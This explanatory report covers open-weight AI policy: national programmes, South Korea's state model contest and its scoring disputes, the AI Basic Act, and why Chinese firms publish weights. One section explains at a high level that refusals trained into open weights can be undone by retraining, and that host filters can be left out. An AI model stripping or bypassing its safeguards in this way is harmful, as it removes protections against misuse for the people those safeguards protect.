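# National open-source AI programmes in Korea, China and the Gulf, and the oversight of models that cannot be recalled

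## Open weights, open source and national AI programmes

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model writes in response to an input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as files, and from then on anyone with suitable computers can run, study and alter the model.

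Governments care about the difference because most depend on someone else's AI. The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power for building and running the most advanced models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Many other states now want sovereign AI, the ability to build or run AI that a foreign supplier cannot cut off. The index listed one project in January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

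### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Users reach it through Anthropic's own service or an approved cloud company, and they never receive the weights. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also offers code and a technical report but no training data. Apertus, from Switzerland, is fully open. Its developers released *Apertus 1.5* (2026) with its weights, training data, code and copies of the model saved during training, so an outsider can retrace how the model was made.

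Companies and newspapers often call every downloadable model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, points out that most of these models are not open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about training, found that 27 of 41 releases offered weights and little else, while 14 included enough material to support outside reproduction. The sample was hand-picked, so these figures give only a rough sense of the proportion among all releases. Openness also varies by country. Lim and Wen noted in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026) that the top American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly downloadable.

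A downloadable model can still come with legal conditions. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the licence for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, required any company earning more than $20 million a month from a product built on it to display the model's name. Kimi K3 has its own licence.

### The case for openness

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer. That matters to hospitals and ministries, as it did to the Swiss canton of Ticino, which adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind frontier models, but CNAS reports that the adapted version does this job better than Meta's Llama Scout.

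Adapting a model also costs far less than building one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of further training for a national language at single-digit millions of dollars per model, compared with hundreds of millions to develop a leading model. Commercial developers have little reason to spend even the smaller sum on a language with few paying users. With open weights, a university or ministry can do this training without asking the developer.

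Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the cost of running pairs of models on security tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap was much smaller for another pair, at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The study used the developers' advertised prices, so the cost to a government of running a model in its own data centre could be different.

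Studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer requires access to its internals, which open weights provide and a closed service doesn't. AISI has a team that does this work on open models. Ai2, an American non-profit that builds the fully open Olmo models, argues that reproducing a result or testing a developer's safety claims also requires the data, code and training records.

Open weights also can't be recalled once someone has downloaded them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. No order to Moonshot could disable a copy of Kimi K3 on a server in Seoul or Abu Dhabi. Nor can a developer retire that copy or quietly change how it behaves, as it could with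 a closed service. But having one version doesn't guarantee access to the next, and the field moves so fast that an old model loses much of its value within a year or two.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decentralised power and safety research among the benefits of open weights.

### What it takes to run a very large model

Downloading Kimi K3 is free. Running it is another matter, and the reason lies in its design.

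Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. In a conventional model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model reads or writes. Kimi K3 is instead a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its layers contain 896 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and for each token the model selects 16 of them, plus two that always run. As a result, only 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the total, are active for any one token. By the usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per active parameter, processing a token takes about 0.2 trillion operations, compared with 5.6 trillion if every parameter were active. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) connects the popularity of this design in China with US export controls on advanced chips, which leave developers there short of computing power.

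Using only some of a model's experts for each token saves computation but not memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in the chips' memory. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* describes an earlier Moonshot model that needs memory for a trillion parameters but runs at about the speed of a model with 32 billion.

Moonshot stores Kimi K3's weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they would come to about 1.4 terabytes, but the actual download is 1,561 gigabytes. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, calculated that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, about 25 too few to hold the weights. Eight of the newer B300 chips have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the deployment guide for a widely used program that runs models, also gives eight top-end chips as the minimum,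 and recommends several machines for production traffic. Hyperstack, another vendor, ran the model for $64 an hour at the discounted rate for spare capacity, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

A government can easily afford such a machine, but most individuals cannot. Serving a whole civil service would take many of them. Smaller open models need far less hardware. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, which fits on one good graphics card.

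### Chips, data centres, base models and hosting

A state that has the weights still needs chips, and the vLLM guide lists chips from Nvidia and AMD, both American companies. A national programme also needs data centres to house the chips, a base model (a trained model from which others are made by further training), and hosting, meaning someone to operate the software through which people use the result. Different companies, under different governments, may control each of these layers.

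Even a single layer can be hard to assign to a country. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI policy and research, notes that "compute sovereignty" can mean where a data centre is, who owns it or who made its chips. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is sovereign only in the first sense, because it is located in the emirate but is part of the American company Oracle's cloud and runs on more than 4,000 chips from Nvidia, which is also American. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer" of American technology to another. US export controls on Nvidia chips, for example, delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

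Hosting with American companies also carries a legal risk. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they would fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) interprets this promise as an admission that American law still applies to those services. France has responded by having French companies run clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology. This changes who operates the system and under whose law, but the technology is still American.

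Running a model in a domestic data centre does not give a country control over it if someone else owns the model. Under OpenAI's programme for governments, a country can run the company's models in domestic data centres but can't inspect or modify them. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, businesses that used them through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

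Open weights address this layer better than any other, but they introduce another foreign supplier. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen, hardly present before 2025, now appears in projects in five countries, including the United Arab Emirates. The alternative is to train from scratch, as about 40 percent of the model projects in the index do, but this sacrifices capability. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

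### Why release cannot be undone

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a file down, which will stop many casual users from finding it. Anyone who already has a copy can still keep it, pass it on or post it elsewhere. The Apertus developers ask people to accept a usage policy before downloading, which gives the developers a way to send out updates and warnings, but recipients decide whether to install the updates.

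A developer that releases a model's weights gives up controls that closed developers keep after launch, including the ability to watch how people use the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to try to break into the systems of about thirty organisations. The company could see this because the group's activity ran through its own service. Closed developers can also ban an account, repair a safeguard for every user at once when someone finds a way round it, and withdraw a model altogether, as happened in June 2026.

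Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't see how the copy is used, ban its user or withdraw it. A repair reaches only those who choose to install it. Moonshot can still do all of these things on its own paid Kimi K3 service, but a user who objects can run the weights elsewhere. Other parties, such as cloud companies, may still notice misuse on their own machines. Closed access doesn't guarantee that misuse will be stopped either. In 2025, intruders got into a small number of their targets despite Anthropic's monitoring.

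Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards in a similar way. A host can use separate programs to filter requests and answers, but anyone who runs the model privately can leave these filters out. Developers train refusals into the weights themselves, but this training mostly changes how the model responds to a request and removes little of what it knows. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can reverse the change with further training. When AISI tested recent open-weight models for cyberattack skills, it found that safeguards hardly got in the way. A well-meaning user can also weaken refusals by accident when training the model on harmless material.

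Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable than adding defences afterwards, because prompting or retraining can't easily give a model knowledge it never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this approach resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than later defences, though it may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI used such techniques on the open-weight models it released in 2025 and reported that maliciously retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. OpenAI ran that test itself, and the safety report still lists the techniques' real-world effectiveness as an open question.

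The size of the largest open models offers some protection for now. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining them takes so much hardware and skill that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Several of its authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The hardware figures for Kimi K3 partly support this argument. The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that only one group needs to remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to use it.

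How much it matters that open weights cannot be recalled depends on what the model can do. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of release may well outweigh the added risk. For stronger models, a common proposal is to assess marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. This is sensible, but marginal risk is hard to estimate in advance. The test also has a flaw when releases come every few months, because each release can pass by adding only a little risk to the one before, while the total risk keeps rising.

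## South Korea's state-run contest for national models

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to produce language models that Korean organisations could train, alter and run without a foreign laboratory. The ministry supplies chips and data, the teams publish their models, and about every six months the ministry drops the weakest. The ministry asked for models that reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. According to ZDNet Korea's *"주사위는 던져졌다"…국대 AI 첫 탈락자, 1차 발표회서 판가름?*, teams have to compare their models with those released in the previous six months, so the target rises while they are still training.

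Many national projects elsewhere start from Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The Korean rules forbid that, and deciding how much a team may borrow has caused almost as much trouble as deciding whose model is best.

### Chips, data and money

Fifteen consortia applied and ten passed a document review, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud (part of the country's main search company), SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the games-industry offshoot NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The consortia also had universities and Korean chip designers as members, and Naver's included the American start-up Twelve Labs.

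The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* puts total public support for the five teams at 200 billion won (about $145 million). Kan and colleagues estimate the government's budget for the whole contest at about $350 million, far less than an American laboratory spends. The ministry set aside about 10 billion won of the money for shared datasets from bodies such as the National Archives and the patent office, and another 20 billion won for broadcast video. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

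The ministry rented chips from two of the contestants. SK Telecom supplied 1,024 Nvidia B200 chips to Upstage and LG, and Naver supplied 1,024 of the older H200 chips to NC AI. As suppliers, the two companies received no state chips for their own first models. Support has since grown. Each of the three remaining teams now has about 1,000 B200s for six months, at a rental cost of about 40 billion won per team, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*.

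In return, the teams proposed release policies that let other companies use their models commercially. LG put the weights of its first entry on Hugging Face. Upstage published its model's weights and the code for running it, but says it does not disclose training code, so the release is open-weight rather than fully open. Kan and colleagues report a stricter rule that requires teams to open-source all of a model's technical components.

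### The January 2026 evaluation

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and 49 experienced users, including heads of AI start-ups, for 25. Digital Today gives the make-up of the benchmark score:

- The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, ran tests of mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety, worth 10 points. LG and SK Telecom both scored 9.2.
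- Thirteen internationally known benchmarks, the same for every team, were worth 20 points. LG came first with 14.4.
- The last 10 points came from five benchmarks on which each team compared its model with a foreign model that it had named as its target. LG and Upstage got full marks.

LG won overall with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said in the ministry's briefing, published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026), that some teams had matched or beaten their targets, but that a gap to the leading models remained. The comparison with chosen targets made the teams look better, since a modest target is easier to match.

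LG's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. It scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by an independent testing company, and ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models. The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* reports that LG trained it on only about half of the data it had because it lacked time and computing power. SK Telecom entered a larger model, A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active (SK Telecom, 2025). Upstage's Solar Open has 100 billion parameters in total.

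The plan was to eliminate one team, but two were eliminated. NC AI was eliminated because of its scores. Naver had scored well enough to stay, but the ministry removed it because part of its model was Chinese.

### What counts as built from scratch

Naver's entry could process images and sound as well as text. Such models use encoders, smaller networks that turn pictures or recordings into numbers the language model can work with. Naver took its encoders, including their weights, from Alibaba's Qwen and kept the weights frozen, so its own training did not change them. Naver disclosed this in its technical report.

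The ministry had asked for a Korean model developed "from model design to pre-training", rather than a foreign model with further training. It was debatable whether that wording allowed a borrowed encoder. Naver told The Asia Business Daily, in *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, that the encoder was a tool it could replace with its own. Kan and colleagues say the ministry did not settle what teams could take from open models until after the teams had submitted their entries. Ryu answered that Naver had never asked.

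The ministry judged independence on three criteria. On the technical criterion, a team could use open-source designs and code, but it had to start from freshly initialised weights, normally random numbers, and do the training itself. On policy, it had to be able to keep developing and operating the model without outside interference or restrictive licences. It also had to credit what it borrowed. Naver's encoders carried no licence restrictions, but Naver did not meet the requirement on weights. It accepted the decision and did not reapply.

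Other teams faced accusations too. On 1 January Seok-hyun Ko, the head of another start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. He cited the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale values inside a model to keep training stable. KoreaTechDesk reports that the weights' cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 96.8 percent.

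That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers normally start LayerNorm weights at one, and most stay positive, so the lists from two unrelated models point in roughly the same direction. If the values in two independent lists have the same average m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²), which is 0.96 when s is a fifth of m.

Upstage made a similar argument the next day at a streamed briefing. It pointed out that these weights make up about 0.0004 percent of Solar Open. It also said that the two models shared only 80,000 vocabulary entries, or 41 percent of Solar Open's 196,000, while related models usually share over 70 percent. Measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap is 53 percent. These figures weaken the accusation but can't show where the weights came from. The training logs and intermediate copies of the model that Upstage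 disclosed are better evidence, because they record its development. Ko apologised. SK Telecom faced a separate complaint about similarities to DeepSeek and, according to Digital Today, replied that the similarities concerned code for running the model.

The ministry cleared both teams of technical violations, though experts criticised how the teams had credited their sources. The ministry has since confirmed that teams may refer to open models if they can document their own development work. In *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*, an industry representative told The Asia Business Daily that all five first-round teams had started from Chinese designs. A Korean entry can therefore have a largely Chinese architecture, as long as a Korean team trained every weight.

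Drawing the line here does little for security of supply, because Alibaba can't withdraw an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. It does more for the ability to build the next model, since a laboratory may release one model and keep its successor closed, as Kan and colleagues warn. The drawback is that Korean teams spend scarce computing power remaking parts they could have had for free.

### Motif and the August 2026 round

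With two teams gone, the ministry advertised a vacant place. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff, won it in February. By July it had trained Motif 3 from scratch, a model with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active. Kan and colleagues put the computing cost, including experiments, at about $15 million, and judged Motif 3 the best open model from outside China at the time.

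The ministry changed the scoring for the second round. The Intelligence Index now supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points and the NIA's tests the other 15. A panel of 185 members of the public joined the 49 experienced users. On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif was out. It withheld the detailed scores at first, then released them on 27 August after Motif objected and the other teams agreed. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, reports them in full:

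| Team and model | Raw index score | Index (25) | NIA (15) | Experts (35) | Experienced users (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35.0 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47.4 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

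Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring. The ministry had divided each raw score by four, as though a team might reach 100. The best models in the world were scoring in the low sixties, so even a large difference in capability earned few extra points.

Officials and reporters disagreed about what had decided the result. Ryu said that no single part had, and that the public panel made no difference. He was right about the public panel, since Motif would still have finished last without it. But the two user panels together did decide who was eliminated, because without them Motif would have had 51.7 points and LG 50.1, and LG would have been eliminated instead.

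The conduct of the user tests therefore matters. Motif asked whether the testers knew which company had made each model, which would have favoured famous names. Kan and colleagues say the testers did know. The ministry defended its weighting by saying that the contest is meant to produce models people will use. It also said that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry asked Artificial Analysis whether Motif's results could be explained by tuning its model to the benchmarks, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). On 11 September the ministry rejected Motif's objection (이, 2026, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*).

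Kan and colleagues also heard that some expert reviewers worried that Motif's foreign investors might take its technology abroad. This worry is strange because anyone abroad can download the model, though investors could still gain access to staff and unpublished methods.

### The gap to the best models

In mid-August, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable 5 scored 63 and 62 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 61. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) cites the ministry's view that a Korean model needed to score more than 57 to meet the 95 percent goal. Motif 3 reached about three-quarters of the top score, and the three models that stayed in the contest reached between half and three-fifths of it.

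All four Korean models beat the leading European and Canadian ones, and Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026) reports that only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40. Motif 3 was the only Korean model to do so. Ryu defended the contest in October by citing Korea's third place in the world, but that ranking relied on Motif 3, whose team the contest had eliminated.

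On 9 November LG opened K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of K-EXAONE 2.0, as a free online service. Version 2.0 has downloadable weights, but at 750 billion parameters it is too big for most developers to run, and LG said that users had complained about the equipment it needs. According to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026), LG measured an improvement of over 70 percent across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks. On AutomationBench, which tests office tasks that involve several software tools, the score rose from 16.9 to 74.6, level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

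LG ran these tests itself, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a light model, not DeepSeek's best. 이 (2026) adds in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that K-EXAONE 2.5 trailed the Chinese GLM-5.3 on three of the four agent benchmarks LG published, and that LG gave no scores for Korean. The new version supports two languages, down from ten.

By 2 December Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version of its index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66, while A.X K2 scored 9 and K-EXAONE 8, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. The best Korean model listed was Upstage's Solar Pro 4, which scored 14 but was not the company's contest entry. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, scored 38. These figures can't be compared with those from August, and Motif 3 does not appear in the new ranking. Even so, the Korean models are much further behind on the new tests than the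 old index suggested.

### The ministry's second programme

The government began to doubt its plan during the first half of 2026. Ryu dates the change to April, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access. Officials spent the next two months consulting companies and experts, who told them that giving each team a few more chips would not close the gap. In August, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI trends changed every three to six months.

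By late September the press was reporting that the ministry might cancel the final round. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, quotes the lawmaker Han Dong-hoon responding to the claim that the world had changed. Han said that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and added, "What was lacking was our strategy."

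On 2 October the ministry said that the contest would continue, with more emphasis on industry-specific models, and that a separate programme would aim to build frontier AI. The government has earmarked 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for this programme, roughly forty times what it is spending on chips for the contest's third round. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that about 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The state would take a stake in the venture instead of giving a grant, so that the public could share in any returns, and private investors would have to match the state's money.

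The timetable depends on parliament approving the 2027 budget in December. The ministry would then invite bids, choose a lead developer as early as February and start work in March, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The contest's last evaluation has moved from the end of 2026 to February 2027. The original plan promised each of the two finalists 1,000 chips throughout 2027. Ryu said the finalists could keep developing models for industry or join the frontier programme, but the ministry is still reviewing the form and scale of its support for them.

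Even the larger programme does not aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. Ryu called that unrealistic and named China's best open models as the standard to reach, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The government would spend billions of dollars to train a Korean equivalent of models that Koreans can already download. That spending is defensible if the government expects Chinese companies to stop publishing their models or distrusts their weights for sensitive work, but it is poor value if the government only wants access to a capable model.

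Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the two programmes can coexist, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (The Korea Times, 2026). He says that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and ministries will probably use it and ignore the contest's models. Bae answers that industry often needs smaller, cheaper and more specialised models. He justifies the frontier programme partly by the need to respond to cyber threats, and Ryu calls its model a strategic asset for national security. If the programme succeeds, the government will have to decide whether to let anyone in the world download the model.

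### What Korean developers build on

The contest's rules bind only its entrants. Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank, examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. The figures come from *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that draws on Korean newspapers.

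Alibaba's Qwen makes up nearly all of the Chinese share, as the base for 864 of the models, or 46.8 percent. LG's EXAONE family accounted for 9.3 percent and Kakao's Kanana for 2.7 percent. All other Korean developers, including SK Telecom and Upstage, together accounted for less than 3 percent. Chinese models were the base for 1.2 percent of new Korean releases in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 79.5 percent in 2023 to its present level.

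A count like this can't show how much of the Korean economy runs on Qwen, because a student's weekend experiment counts as much as a bank's customer-service model. The second-round contest models had also been out for only a few weeks when the study period ended. But the study does expose a mismatch, because Qwen comes in many sizes, including small ones that a developer can retrain cheaply, while the contest has rewarded teams for building models of several hundred billion parameters.

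The government is also trying to create demand for Korean models directly. "AI for Everyone", a set of free public services from groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, is due to open on 15 December. Each group must use models designed and trained in Korea for at least half of its service, and the state won't subsidise foreign ones. Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'* reports a target of five million monthly users and 250 billion won of further funding from next year. The government has said the services perform 90 percent as well as paid foreign ones. An industry source quoted by IT之家 asked the government to disclose which foreign models and tests that figure was based on, and how much the services had relied on foreign models during testing.

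### Safety testing in the contest

Safety has been a small part of the score. In January the NIA's tests, worth 10 points in all, included reliability and safety questions prepared with Korea's AI Safety Institute. In August the NIA tested eight areas, including safety and "social safety". If all eight had counted equally, those two would have been worth 3.75 points out of 100. Experts could also reward attention to safety in their own assessments, and Seoul Shinmun reports that they praised LG for how it managed model risks.

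The published scoring schemes set no minimum for safety, so a team could in principle do badly on every safety question and still advance. They also list no test of whether a model's refusals persist after further training, which is the obvious thing to check before an open release. Independence, by contrast, was a condition of staying in the contest, and Naver lost its place for failing to meet it despite a passing score.

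This may do little harm at the current level of Korean models, because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can already get a stronger one. The case for a stricter test grows if K-EXAONE or its successors catch up with the best Chinese models, as LG and the ministry hope.

### The AI Basic Act and its compute threshold

South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes it as the first national law to put safety duties on the most advanced models. The duties in Article 32 apply to "high-performance" AI, which the accompanying decree defines by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ cumulative floating-point operations (FLOP).

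A company above the compute threshold may have to run a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout the system's life and report on them to the government, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The draft rules combined that threshold with an assessment of risk, according to Baker Botts's *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" uses such as recruitment and loan decisions, whatever the size of the model. Enforcement has begun leniently. The ministry refused to postpone the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily, Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

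The contest's models almost certainly fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. K-EXAONE, with 23 billion active parameters, would have needed more than 700 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and Motif 3 more than 1,200 trillion. Developers of large open models usually report using tens of trillions. The supply of chips also suggests that the models fall short. A thousand B200s running for six months at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a seventh of the threshold.

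The frontier programme, however, could exceed the Act's compute threshold. Ten thousand chips of that speed would take a little over four months to do so, and Vera Rubin chips are faster. If the programme goes ahead as planned, the state could become part-owner of one of the first Korean models subject to the Act's safety duties.

Compute thresholds can miss large mixture-of-experts models, which take far less compute to train than their size suggests. Even Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A foreign open-weight model could therefore be much stronger than anything made in Korea and still fall outside Article 32.

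Open release also makes the Act harder to apply. The law firm Shin & Kim summarises the Act's two regulated roles as a developer, who "develops and provides AI", and a deployer, who offers products or services based on a developer's AI. On that wording, publishing weights seems to count as providing AI, and a Korean company that builds a service on downloaded Qwen weights is a deployer. Someone who runs the same weights privately seems to fall outside both roles, because they provide nothing to anyone. The duty to manage risks throughout a system's life is hard to apply to downloaded copies of a model such as K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG cannot monitor.

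## China's open-weight developers, from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Korean developers who build on Qwen are using a model that Alibaba spent heavily to make and then gave away. Several other Chinese companies do the same with their best models. The companies have commercial reasons for this, and the Chinese government has separate reasons for allowing it.

### Zhipu's change of course after DeepSeek R1

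DeepSeek, a start-up spun out of a hedge fund, published the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that it came so close to the best American models, at such low cost, that Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but later switched to open weights. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Zixuan Li, who manages its global partnerships, said in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*. He explained that Zhipu had learned from R1 that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its own service.

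Li's other reason was trust. Many American companies won't send data to a Chinese company's servers, so a closed Chinese model has little chance of reaching them. They may accept the same model if it runs on their own chips or with an American host. Some Chinese customers won't send data even to Zhipu or Alibaba. A global reputation also helps developers sell in China, because Chinese businesses pay attention to it.

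Moonshot also decided to publish the weights of its later Kimi models, because the first, which was closed, had attracted so little interest, according to Webster and Xu in *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026). Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the general shift towards open weights partly to competition and partly to researchers who want credibility among their peers abroad.

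The drawback is that customers can take the model and pay nothing. Li says they often ask Zhipu how its service differs from the version they can run themselves. Zhipu tries to offer faster answers, built-in search and a subscription for programmers. Li thinks winning even 5 percent of Claude's users would give Zhipu a huge market.

### Too few chips to serve everyone

Chinese developers also lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Spending figures also suggest a large gap, though a smaller one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested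 less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was higher, at $98 billion.

This shortage has affected Moonshot. After it released Kimi K2.5 early in 2026, some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars to secure priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new users. An outside host solves this problem by paying for the chips itself, but until K3, Moonshot had no claim on what the host earned.

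Alibaba is in a different position because it runs China's largest cloud business. According to AI Central, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who use a free Qwen model on their own machines will later need cloud computing for their finished products. A free model can therefore bring Alibaba paying customers. DeepSeek has no comparable cloud, but it has reportedly installed models on site at Chinese public bodies. By one count, at least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of its models by March 2025.

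### Alibaba's alternation between open and closed flagships

Alibaba has published Qwen models since 2023 but for three years kept its best ones, the Max series, closed. Cheung and Wang describe Chinese press reports in January 2026 of a dispute over this policy. The technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while management cared more about revenue from paid access.

For a few months management seemed to have won. Alibaba had published a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, but the Qwen3.6 models on Qwen's list of open releases have 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. Alibaba sold the most powerful version of Qwen3.6 only through its own service. In April it said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable for paying customers. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks business reasons explain this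 best, since Alibaba has the servers to meet demand and other cloud services to sell.

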